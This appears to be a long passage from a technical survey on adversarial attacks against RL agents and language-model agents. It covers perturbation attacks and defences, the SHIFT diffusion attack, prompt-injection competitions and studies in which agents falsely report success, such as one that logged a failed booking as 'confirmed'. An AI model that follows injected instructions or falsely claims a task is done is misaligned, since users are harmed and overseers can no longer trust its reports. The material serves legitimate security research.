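- **Mistaking a missing gradient for robustness.** If a policy chooses its preferred action with probability 0.99999, the gradient of that probability is almost zero and a gradient attack barely moves. Another observation in B(s) may still change the action. The tester can attack the network's scores before it converts them to probabilities, or use a trained attacker that needs no gradients.
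- **Stopping the attack too early.** The tester should add gradient steps or training time until the return stops falling. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2020 by raising the number of steps from 10 to 50 for their most robust Atari agents. Increasing ε gives another check. A larger B(s) contains every observation in the smaller one, so if the measured return clearly rises with ε, the attack is not working properly.
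- **Attacking the wrong system.** If the deployed agent filters its input or has an alarm, the attacker must train against the filter and the alarm as well. The Go programs in the previous section never lost to the adversary they had trained against, but they did lose to a new one.
- **Leaving out the agent's memory.** A false observation can stay in a recurrent agent's memory and affect its actions many steps later. The attacker's problem is then an MDP only if its state includes that memory. An attacker who sees just the environment's state has a partially observable problem and may miss the best attack.
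- **Averaging over attacks.** Sun and colleagues rank agents by their average return across several attacks. For the undefended Hopper agent, the five attacks in the table average 1,020, but PA-AD alone leaves 160. Adding more weak attacks would raise the average without making the agent any safer, and a real attacker would simply use the strongest.

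## Training and defending agents against perturbed observations

Most builders first try adversarial training, a standard defence for image classifiers. During training, an attack perturbs some or all of the agent's observations, and the agent learns from the resulting rewards as usual.

### Training on attacked observations

Simply training an agent on attacked observations often makes it worse. Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained PPO agents on three simulated robots, attacking either half or all of the training steps with the weak form of critic attack, which searches for observations with a low V. Without an attack at test time, the Hopper agent's return fell from 3,168 with ordinary training to 174 when half the training steps were attacked, and to 6 when all were. DQN agents trained on attacked Atari frames still learned to play but gained no protection. In Pong, one such agent scored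 10 without an attack and −21 with one.

The collapse in clean return is avoidable. When Zhang and colleagues repeated training against critic attacks in 2021, the Hopper agent's clean return was 2,755. But the strongest attack lowered its return to 291, while an undefended agent kept 636. The researchers attribute this to weak attacks in training, which leave the agent unprepared for a stronger attacker.

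### Penalising changes of action

A builder can instead limit how much any attacker could change the agent's actions. The bound discussed earlier ties the loss of return to the largest change in action probabilities across B(s), and the regulariser that Zhang and colleagues derived from it makes that change part of the training loss. For PPO, which draws each part i of the action from a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the penalty is

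½ Σₛ max over o ∈ B(s) of Σᵢ (μᵢ(o) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ².

The first sum runs over the states in the training data. If a perturbation can move one motor command from 0.3 to 0.5 and σ is 0.2, that command adds 0.5 to the penalty. A change to 0.32 would add only 0.005, so the penalty is mostly on large changes.

DQN picks the action with the highest Q, so its penalty concerns the gap between the preferred action a* and its best rival:

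Σₛ max{ max over o ∈ B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(o, a) − Q(o, a*)], −c }.

If another action scores 0.2 higher than a* at some observation in B(s), state s adds 0.2 to the penalty. Once a* scores at least c higher than every other action at all observations in B(s), the penalty has no further effect.

Training the agent now includes a search for the worst o, which is itself a small attack. A noisy gradient search can underestimate the maximum. Convex relaxation overestimates it by replacing the network with simpler functions that bound its output, and lowering this upper estimate also limits the true maximum. The relaxation slows the calculation by a constant factor. The table gives each PPO agent's return without an attack and under the strongest of five attacks.

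| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| Half the steps attacked | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| Penalty, gradient search | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| Penalty, convex relaxation | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

Even without an attack, the penalty raised the agent's return in Humanoid. In Atari, under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 1/255, the penalised agent kept its perfect score of 21 in Pong. In Freeway, it scored 30 with or without the attack, while the undefended agent's score fell from 34 to 0.

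The defence protects agents less against stronger attacks. The trained attackers of 2021 lowered the penalised Hopper agent's return to 1,076. The penalised HalfCheetah agent kept a return of 3,028 under attack, but its return without an attack was only 3,632, about half the undefended agent's 7,117. The defence also depends on the perturbation budget used in training. When Sun and Zheng applied changes of 15/255 to penalised agents trained for changes of 1/255, scores fell to about −21 in Pong and 0 in Freeway.

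A heavier penalty does not solve this. On Hopper, the largest weight that Zhang and colleagues tried reduced the return without an attack to 1,436. At every weight they tried, the agents earned less under attack than agents trained by their next method.

### Alternating with a learned attacker

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) holds the agent fixed while updating an attacker with PPO, then holds the attacker fixed while updating the agent, and repeats. Because the attacker improves along with the agent, the agent can't settle on a defence against one weak attack.

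While the attacker is fixed, the agent is solving a POMDP, so memory should help. Zhang and colleagues first checked this in the small grid world where an attacker had repeatedly led an agent into a trap. A planner that knew the attacker's rule produced a controller with eight memory states, and this controller earned nearly the full reward under the same attack. For the robots, they gave the agents an LSTM. The table gives the clean return and the lowest attacked return of the agent with median robustness in each setting:

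| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, no memory | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Undefended, LSTM | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| Penalty, no memory | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA, no memory | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
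| ATLA, LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA, LSTM and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

An LSTM without adversarial training gave little or no protection. Training the LSTM with ATLA raised the return under attack in all four tasks. Adding the penalty raised the return further, most of all on Ant, whose observation has the most entries. The penalty makes the network less sensitive to small input changes, while ATLA is meant to find policies that rely less on observations an attacker can exploit. Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA without memory beats the penalty on Hopper and Walker2d, but in their table the penalty has the higher return on both.

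They also found that the agent did worse when its policy and value estimates were trained on the true state instead of the perturbed one. This fits the earlier warning about critics that see only the state.

The results for LSTM agents may be somewhat too favourable, because the published attack algorithm does not give the attacker access to the agent's memory. ATLA also spends half of its updates on the attacker, and Sun and Zheng consider it too computationally demanding for large environments such as Atari games played from pixels.

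### Worst-case value and regret

Like the MAD attack, the penalty measures how much an action changes but not how much harm the change does. A worst-case value takes the consequences into account. For action a in state s, it is

W(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′),

where V is the value under the worst possible attack, as defined earlier.

WocaR, a method by Liang and colleagues, adds an estimate of the worst-case return to the training objective. It also gives more weight to states where the best and worst actions differ most in value. In Sun and Zheng's Freeway tests, WocaR scored 24.9 under the PA-AD attack at 1/255, and the penalised agent scored 20.1. At 3/255, they scored 12.3 and 9.5.

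WocaR's score then rose to 21.6 at a perturbation budget of 15/255, although a larger budget should never help the agent. Sun and Zheng found that this agent moved forward whatever was on the screen. Like the coin-flip policy, it was hard to attack because it ignored its observations.

Minimising worst-case regret is a less cautious objective than maximising worst-case return. Regret is how much the agent loses compared with the best action for the true state. Suppose an observation could come from two states. Moving earns 10 in the first and −1 in the second, and waiting earns 0 in both. An agent that maximises its worst-case return waits, because 0 is better than −1. An agent that minimises its worst-case regret moves, because moving has a worst-case regret of 1 and waiting has one of 10. If moving in the second state earned −100 instead, both agents would wait. Minimising regret therefore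 suits a builder who can accept small losses and wants the agent to keep doing its job.

### Training attacks that leave something to learn

Very strong training attacks can leave the agent with nothing to learn from. If an attacker always makes the agent fall off a bridge it has to cross, no behaviour earns a reward. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) therefore adjust the strength of the attack to the agent's situation.

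Let Q_clean be the best value an action can have without an attack, and Q_worst the best it can have under the strongest attack. An attack is α-reward-preserving if an agent adapted to it could still achieve at least

Q_worst + α(Q_clean − Q_worst)

for every state and action. Suppose that a bridge earns 10 without an attack and 0 under the strongest one, while a detour earns 8 and 2. If the attack takes as much as the rule allows, α = 0.3 leaves the bridge worth 3 and the detour 3.8, so the agent learns to take the detour. With α = 0.7 the values are 7 and 6.2, and it learns to cross the bridge carefully. The two routes are equal at α = ½.

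The method chooses the direction and the size of each perturbation separately. A critic learns to predict the return at each size, and training uses these predictions to pick a suitable size for the current state and action. Schott and colleagues report that intermediate values of α made agents robust to a wide range of perturbation sizes without lowering their performance on unperturbed inputs, and worked better than a fixed or randomly chosen size. In a grid world with attacks on movement, a standard robust planner became so cautious that it avoided the goal, while their version with α = 0.3 reached it.

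A real attacker has no reason to preserve any reward, so an agent trained this way still needs testing against full-strength attacks. If the strongest attack can remove all reward everywhere, the rule also leaves the best clean policy unchanged. The agent may then learn to recover from errors, but it has no incentive to take a safer route.

### Acting on every state that remains possible

The defences so far make the agent less sensitive to false observations. Another approach is to work out what the true state could be. Sun and Zheng's agent keeps the set M of possible states described earlier and chooses the action with the best worst case over that set:

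π(M) = argmaxₐ min over s ∈ M of Q(s, a).

This is a Bayes filter without probabilities. The prediction step is the same, but the correction step only checks whether a state could have produced the observation, because the agent doesn't know how often the attacker would choose that observation. The agent uses the same rule during and after training, whereas the penalised DQN chooses actions from true states during training and from perturbed ones afterwards.

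The method assumes that the agent knows the attacker's budget. In the earlier example, the robot believes its reported position is wrong by at most two cells. Suppose it is in cell 14 and the attacker reports "10". The robot concludes that it is in one of cells 8 to 12. It then moves one cell to the right, receives "11", and concludes that it is in one of cells 9 to 13, although it is now in cell 15. If the shift stays at four cells, the set never includes the true position and the robot cannot detect the error. If the shift suddenly changed, the set might become empty, which would at least show that the assumption was wrong.

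With continuous states, the exact set is too hard to compute, so Sun and Zheng use a recurrent network that works like a particle filter. They train it on episodes with a random agent and a random attacker, so the method also assumes that the real attacker's observations resemble the ones in training. In a continuous grid world, under PA-AD with a budget of 0.5, this agent scored 177 points, the undefended DQN −36 and the penalised one −68. Under a gradient attack of the same size, the agent scored −71 with only the pessimistic rule, 46 with only the estimated states and 176 with both. These scores are averages of ten episodes. Sun and Zheng leave open whether a stronger attacker could manipulate the agent's belief.

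### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

Changing many pixels slightly usually produces an image that the game could never draw, and a defence can exploit this. A diffusion model is trained on clean frames with noise added in small steps. It learns to predict the noise, so running the steps backwards turns a noisy image into a plausible clean one. In DP-DQN, the version of Sun and Zheng's method for images, the agent adds a little noise to the frame it receives and runs several reverse steps. The resulting candidate frames replace the set M.

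DMBP, a defence by Yang and Xu, also gives the diffusion model the recent history, and can be placed in front of an existing agent. In filtering terms, the model predicts the next frame from the history and corrects the prediction using the received frame. DMBP assumes that the attack leaves the meaning of the image intact, so that removing unnatural detail recovers the true frame. This assumption takes the place of a known observation function.

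Under that assumption, the builder does not need to know the attack budget. DP-DQN trained with a budget of 1/255 still scored 19.3 in Pong and 28.8 in Freeway when PA-AD used a budget of 15/255. The denoiser contributed most of the robustness in Pong, where an ordinary DQN using it scored 18.8 and the pessimistic rule alone scored −21. The defense slows decisions and somewhat lowers the clean return. In Freeway, the clean return fell from 34 to 28.8 with the slower of two diffusion models and to 31.2 with the faster one.

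### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate proves that no attack within a given budget can succeed, whereas a test only shows that the attacks tried have failed. The simplest certificate covers one action. Suppose an agent prefers "up" to "stay" by a margin of 0.02, which depends on three inputs with weights 2, −1 and 0.5. If each input can change by up to 1/255, the margin can change by at most 3.5/255, or about 0.014, so the action is certain to stay the same. If each input can change by up to 3/255, the margin can change by about 0.041, which is more than 0.02, so the action can't be certified.

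Convex relaxation bounds a deep network's outputs, but the bounds usually become looser with every layer, so an action can be safe even though nobody can certify it. Zhang and colleagues trained penalised DQN agents with gradient search that kept a score of 21 in Pong under attack, but they could certify none of the agents' actions in that game. When they trained with convex relaxation instead, they could certify every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner, all at a perturbation budget of 1/255.

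A deployed agent can run a similar check on the frame it receives. If it would take the same action for every image within ε of that frame, it would also take that action for the true frame, which must be one of those images. This certificate only shows that the attack did not change the action, which may still be a bad one.

If every action in an episode is certified, the attack cannot change the return, because the agent takes the same actions from the same states. A single uncertified action removes this guarantee, because one wrong action may lead the agent to states it never visited in the clean episodes. In BankHeist, about 16 actions in 1,000 are uncertified. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider it impossible to certify the return for most tasks.

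Adding random noise to an agent's inputs limits how much an attacker can change the outcome of a whole episode. If the agent adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every input, and the attacker's changes over the episode, joined into one vector, have length at most Δ, then the KL divergence between clean and attacked episodes is at most Δ²/(2σ²). The probability of winning, or of any other outcome, therefore changes by at most Δ/(2σ). With σ = 0.2, changing ten pixels by 1/255 in one frame can shift this probability by at most about 3 percentage points. Changing every pixel of one 84 × 84 frame by that amount raises the limit to 82 points. The guarantee is useful only against an attacker who can change very little, and the agent must still perform well with the added noise.

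### False frames that look real

All these image defences assume that a perturbation leaves the scene recognisable. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the defences look strong because standard attacks barely change what an image shows. Even at 15/255 per pixel, the pedestrians in a driving scene stay where they are. Their attack, SHIFT, generates a new frame with a different meaning:

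1. Before the attack, a diffusion model learns from clean episodes to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions.
2. During the attack, the gradient of Q(s, π(o)) steers the generated frame o towards one that makes the agent choose a bad action for the true state s.
3. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild clean frames, steers the result back towards images that it can rebuild accurately, which keeps them realistic.

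SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history. When a car approaches a crossing with a pedestrian, SHIFT-O can lead the car to drive on by showing the road as it is but without the pedestrian. SHIFT-I continues the false history that the agent has already seen, so it can have the same effect by showing the car as having passed the crossing.

Sun and colleagues tested the attack on six DQN agents in four Atari games, Doom (a shooting game) and AirSim (a driving simulator). CAR-DQN, one of the defended agents, is trained to minimize the largest error in its value estimates instead of the average error. Each pair of figures gives the mean returns over ten runs under SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I, with the attack applied at every step. Without an attack, the undefended agent scores 21 in Pong, 34.1 in Freeway and 40.3 in AirSim.

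| Agent | Pong | Freeway | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| Penalty | −21.0 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
| WocaR | −21.0 / −21.0 | 20.2 / 20.2 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 / −21.0 | 10.2 / 15.0 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 / −20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

In Pong, only DMBP won a meaningful number of points under SHIFT-O, and no agent did under SHIFT-I. The difference between SHIFT and standard attacks is clearest for DP-DQN in Freeway. A gradient attack at 15/255 changed 3% of its actions and left it with a score of 29.0, while SHIFT-I changed 51% and left it with 10.6.

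The claim that SHIFT lowers returns by more than half does not hold in Freeway, where the penalised agent and WocaR kept more than half of the score an undefended agent gets without an attack. This may be only weak evidence that either is robust, since an agent that always moves forward scores about 21. In AirSim, DMBP's result under SHIFT-O has a standard deviation of 12, so ten runs are too few to distinguish it from DP-DQN's.

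SHIFT can also attack only the quarter of steps where the choice of action matters most. Under this restriction, an agent defended by DMBP scored 31.0 in Freeway against SHIFT-O but only 14.6 against SHIFT-I. These scores are not comparable, because SHIFT-I still shows imaginary frames during the other steps to keep the false history consistent, although it no longer designs them to induce bad actions.

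### How hidden and how practical the attack is

SHIFT's frames had the lowest autoencoder error of all the attacks compared, but the attack minimises that same error while generating them. For a more informative, independent test, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise images made by diffusion models. In Pong it flagged 98% of ordinary generated frames but only about 3% of SHIFT-O's and 4% of SHIFT-I's. They suspect that steering a frame towards bad actions also removes the usual traces of a diffusion model. However, the classifier's training data included no SHIFT frames, and a defender who expected the attack could add some.

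Two other detectors checked for unusually large changes between successive frames, and neither detected SHIFT. They also missed an attack that rotated the whole image by one degree, so they were weak tests of how hard SHIFT is to detect.

Sun and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between changing the meaning of a scene, staying consistent with what the agent has already seen, and staying close to the true scene. Pixel noise achieves the last two but leaves the meaning unchanged. SHIFT-O changes the meaning and stays close to the true scene, but its changes do not fit the history, as when a pedestrian vanishes between two frames. SHIFT-I generates observations that are consistent over time but drift away from the true scene, so a single true frame can expose the attack.

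The trade-off describes existing attacks, and Sun and colleagues leave open whether a better attack could avoid it. An attack could do so in some situations, such as when a traffic light has just turned red. A frame that still shows green makes a different action seem right, fits the history and alters only a few pixels.

The attacker in these experiments has great advantages. He sees the true state in real time, can replace the whole frame, has a clean copy of the environment, and knows the agent's policy and every defence. Generating each frame takes about 0.2 seconds on a desktop graphics card, which is too slow for many cameras. The agents were also at a disadvantage, because Sun and colleagues did not stack frames, and only the two diffusion defences used any history. The researchers left out two game-theoretic defences, GRAD and PROTECTED, which take more than 20 hours to train even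 on simple simulated robots.

Better training could still help against SHIFT-O, because an agent with memory might notice that the pedestrian has vanished. But if SHIFT-I's frames fit the history perfectly and no true frame arrives, no policy can detect the attack from its observations, so the agent needs information that the attacker does not control.

### Protecting the observation itself

Redundant sensors can shrink the perturbation set before observations reach the policy. Suppose a vehicle measures its position in three independent ways, each accurate to within half a metre, and uses the middle value. If an attacker takes over one sensor, the middle value still lies between the other two readings or equals one of them, even if the attacker reports a position 40 metres away. The error is therefore at most half a metre, which the penalty or a pessimistic policy may be able to handle.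 An attacker who controls two sensors can cause an error of any size.

The sensors must also have different weaknesses. Three identical cameras will all record the same misleading poster, but radar may show that there is no object behind it.

Authentication protects the connection between the sensor and the policy. The camera and the computer share a secret key, and the camera uses it to calculate a short code from each frame and a running number. The computer repeats the calculation and rejects any frame whose code does not match. An attacker without the key cannot replace a frame, as SHIFT does, or replay an old one. An attacker can still block frames, so the agent needs a safe response when they stop arriving. Authentication also does not protect against a false GPS signal or an object in front of the lens, because the sensor generates a valid code for whatever it records.

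A consistency check compares observations that should agree. If SHIFT-I makes a car appear 12 metres further along the road when its wheels have covered only 3 metres, the mismatch with the wheel sensor reveals the false frames. The same check would miss SHIFT-O, which removes the pedestrian but shows the car's own movement correctly. Detecting the missing pedestrian requires a second view of the crossing.

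When a trusted measurement is slow or expensive, the agent can take it at random steps. If it checks 5% of steps, it has a 64% chance of catching an attack that lasts 20 steps, but only a 10% chance of catching one that lasts two. Checking only the steps that seem important is risky, because the agent judges importance from observations the attacker may have changed. For example, an attack that hides a pedestrian can also make the road seem safe enough to skip the check.

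Every check also needs a threshold and a response. Sensors disagree slightly even without an attack, so a strict threshold causes false alarms, while a loose one lets larger perturbations go undetected. A car can slow down when its sensors disagree, but a walking robot that suddenly stops may fall. An attacker can also exploit the response. If the car brakes at every alarm, he can stop it in traffic by making two sensors disagree.

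## Language-model agents that act on text and screenshots

A language-model agent runs a language model in a loop. The model receives a web page, a screenshot or the output of a software tool, and writes the next action, such as a click or a command. A program carries out the action and returns the result to the model. Developers increasingly train these agents by reinforcement learning, and many researchers describe the agents' tasks as POMDPs.

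### A web task as a POMDP

*AMBER* (2026), which trains a web agent, defines each part of the POMDP for browsing. In a hotel booking, the parts are roughly these:

| Part | In a hotel booking |
|---|---|
| State | Records on the hotel's server, the user's account and files, what other customers are doing |
| Action | A click, typed text or a call to a tool |
| Transition probabilities | How the website and browser respond |
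| Observation | A screenshot, the page's code or a text outline of its buttons and fields |
| Reward | 1 if the agent completes the task, otherwise 0 |
| Memory | The text that the program passes back to the model at each step |

*STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) points out that the agent has no access to the full state of the browser and that pages can change without any action on its part. For example, another customer may take the last room while the agent is filling in the booking form.

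An agent's own actions can also have effects it never sees. *World of Workflows* (2026) tested this on 234 tasks in a simulated company system with over 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows. Leading models consistently failed to predict the side effects of their actions and broke the tasks' constraints without noticing.

### The context window as memory

The simplest agents put their whole history into the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. This loses nothing as long as the history fits. If each page takes 10,000 tokens (short pieces of words), a 200,000-token window is full after 20 pages. Even before the window fills, long histories add irrelevant material and often lead to redundant actions, according to *PABU* (2026).

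Most agents therefore drop their oldest steps or replace them with a summary, and *Memex(RL)* (2026) notes that both lose evidence. If a summary records the hotel and the dates but not that the room is non-refundable, the agent can no longer tell a refundable booking from a non-refundable one, and the two call for different actions. *Memex(RL)* instead stores the original text outside the context window and trains the agent to look it up when needed.

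Summaries also tend to lose uncertainty. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticises existing memory systems for storing conclusions from noisy observations as settled facts. In the Tiger problem, this would mean hearing one growl and recording "the tiger is on the left". *Belief-State Engine* (2026) avoids this by calculating the belief in a separate program and showing the language model only the resulting probabilities. It reports higher returns and better calibrated beliefs on the Tiger problem and a simulated network attack. However, the method needs a model of the environment, which nobody has for the open web.

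In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to do long tasks and write its own summaries along the way. The trained model solved 66.4% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified and 26.2% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The original model, which also had to summarise, solved 59.8% and 21.3%. Some of the gain may come from extra practice at such tasks, so this comparison does not show how much of it came from better summaries.

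In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained agents to handle each subtask in a separate branch and then keep only a short account of the outcome. On research and software tasks, these agents matched or beat agents that kept their full history, with an active context one tenth the size. They also significantly outperformed agents that relied on summaries, so what an agent discards and when seems to matter more than how much it discards.

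### A booking with no confirmation

Suppose that an agent fills in a hotel's form and clicks "Pay", but the next page never loads. The server may or may not have recorded the booking, and the screen looks the same either way. Suppose also that 90% of payments go through, that the confirmation page fails to load after 5% of successful payments, and that it never loads after a failed one. The probability that the room is booked is then

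0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.31.

An agent that ignores the missing confirmation still puts the probability that the room is booked at 0.9. It tells the user that the room is booked and is wrong more than two-thirds of the time, even without an attack.

The user's list of bookings would show whether the booking exists. Opening it takes one more page load, perhaps a few seconds and several thousand tokens. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for opening the list and gains 10 for making a single booking and reporting it correctly. It loses 100 for a false report, because the user arrives without a room, and 50 for a double booking. For simplicity, a second payment always works.

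| What the agent does next | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Reports that the room is booked | −65.9 |
| Pays again | −8.6 |
| Checks the list, then pays again only if the booking is missing | 9 |

Checking the list serves the same purpose as listening for the tiger, but it is less useful if the list is out of date. If a new booking appears immediately only 80% of the time, an agent that pays again whenever the booking is missing will sometimes book twice, and its expected reward falls from 9 to 5.3. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking the state before repeating any action whose outcome is unclear. It found that this reduced duplicate actions, but notes that a check that reads old data can still mislead the agent.

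*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) documents a run in which an agent booking flights clicked a button, waited without taking the snapshot that would have shown the result, and announced success. It then created two calendar events with a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete. The calendar events make the error harder to correct, because anyone who later sees them finds what seems to be independent evidence of a booking.

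### How often agents report success falsely

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the true state of a database in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Agents designed to signal when they had finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. The rate of false success was higher on easier tasks because agents claimed to be done after exploring only briefly.

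Some of these agents make errors that they could have avoided using the observations they already had. In *RUIBench* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex controlled robots in 30 tasks. Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of its failed episodes and Codex in 70.9%. The researchers then showed a fresh model only the final camera frames that the agents had received, and it recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. In those cases the frames showed the failure but the agent missed it, so a better camera would not have helped. Both agents also made most of their false claims without looking again.

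Incomplete data from a tool can mislead an agent, because a list with missing rows can look exactly like a complete but shorter one. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) introduced faults into tools and found that 6% to 26% of the affected runs ended with a confident, made-up answer. The rate reached 38% when the tool returned only part of the data. When the tool refused outright, which is easy to recognise, the agent usually admitted failure.

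Requiring agents to check their work before claiming success makes their claims more reliable. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents on 13 computer-aided design tasks, with 156 attempts in each condition. Agents that worked in a single pass failed silently in 14.1% of attempts, compared with 3.2% for agents that had to measure their design before claiming success. The share of claims that were correct rose from 64.1% to 96.0%. The measuring agents could also correct their work and completed 77.6% of attempts, up from 64.1%, so the improvement reflects better designs as well as more accurate reports.

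### Inserted text, deceptive pages and altered images

Anyone who can write on a page that an agent reads can influence what it observes. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text that leads the agent to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and met set criteria for concealing it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. A model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general ability did.

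*INFUSE* (2026) likewise found no steady improvement with newer models. On average, a language-model judge classified 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while a rule-based check classified 15.4% as compromised. By the judge's count, attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

Deceptive pages can mislead agents without hidden commands. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, found that agents clicked adversarial pop-ups 86% of the time. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested designs that also target people, such as those that lead shoppers into unwanted spending. Across 700 web tasks, these designs steered the leading agents of the time to the bad outcome in over 70% of cases, compared with 31% for people.

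An attacker can also alter an image on the screen. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) optimised small image patches to trigger commands, and followed 600 cases from the screenshot through the model's output to the effect on the computer. The success rates at successive stages were 84.5%, 47.0% and 20.3%, the last for the complete chain. Testing only the model's output would have overstated the damage about fourfold, though an attack that affects the computer in one case out of five is still serious.

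### What developers report

An attacker's chance of success depends on the number of attempts allowed. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time within one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success 99% of the time. The observed rate of 63% suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others, so an average over situations can hide a few in which attacks nearly always succeed.

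More recent models do considerably better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 1,810 attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan had an estimated success rate, with 15 attempts per scenario, of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports 2.0% after 15 attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test, but the two companies may not have used the same attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test, but adds that in some cases Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

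In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios with extra safeguards on, while 3.7% succeeded without them. The result with safeguards is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and that limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

Outside researchers continue to find attacks that work on deployed agents. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* describes the security firm Zenity's August 2026 demonstrations against five AI browsing products, including Anthropic's browser extension. Zenity planted text in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts, and made agents send phishing emails and delete cloud servers. The demonstrations show that these attacks are possible, but not how often a typical attempt succeeds.

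### No natural distance between texts

SA-MDPs usually limit B(s) to states within a distance ε of s, which works poorly for text. Changing "your booking is confirmed" to "your booking is not confirmed" adds four characters and reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning. The number of changed characters is therefore a poor measure of how harmful or visible an attack is.

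It makes more sense to limit where the attacker can write. *MIRAGE* (2026), which attacks agents that read screenshots, confines the attacker to one region of the page and leaves the trusted parts unchanged. For a hotel site, B(s) might contain every version of the page in which one review holds any text of up to 500 characters. With 95 printable characters, there are about 10⁹⁸⁹ possible full-length reviews. A tester can't try them all, but the limit matches something a real attacker could do.

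An attack's success also depends on where the injection is placed, so a result for one channel is weak evidence about another. In *LivePI* (2026), injections through group chats succeeded against every model tested, while those through email succeeded 2% to 20% of the time.

A planted review is a real part of the website, and the agent sees it accurately, so strictly speaking the attacker has changed the state, as the robot did by lying down in front of the runner. The SA-MDP applies only if the tester defines the state as just the facts that matter to the task, such as the price and whether the room is free, and excludes text written by the attacker.

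### Text that acts as an instruction

Inserted text can mislead an agent about the state, like any false observation in an SA-MDP. For example, it can describe a hotel as full when rooms are free. Inserted text can also change the agent's goal, because a language model receives the user's request and the page's contents in the same context window. An instruction in a hotel review can cause the agent to send the user's details to a stranger, even if the agent has correct information about which rooms are free.

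The two effects need different tests. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) isolates the effect of false evidence by pairing two versions of each task, one with a misleading chart and one with an honest chart. The workflow, available actions and scoring stay the same. The chart contains no instructions, so an agent could fail this test even if it ignored every command on a web page.

### Which defences carry over

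Adversarial training transfers well to language-model agents. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker, GPT-Red, against models that learned to resist it, much as ATLA alternates between training the agent and training the attacker. The Decoder reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and extended the approach for Astra.

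In OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, the share of injections that succeeded fell from 3.77% for the earlier model to 0.21% for Astra, about 18 times lower. On Gray Swan's attacks, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. If attempts are independent, the success rate per attempt was about 3.5 times lower. The smaller gain against outside attacks fits the results for Go programs, which also resisted the attackers they had trained against better than new ones.

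Penalties for changing an action when the observation changes slightly do not carry over to language-model agents in their usual form. An agent should act differently when "confirmed" becomes "not confirmed", and such a penalty would train it not to. Certificates based on small numerical changes also fail, because they do not cover a newly inserted sentence. Diffusion models that clean up images might remove an optimised patch, but there is no reason to expect them to remove a pop-up that looks like an ordinary part of a page.

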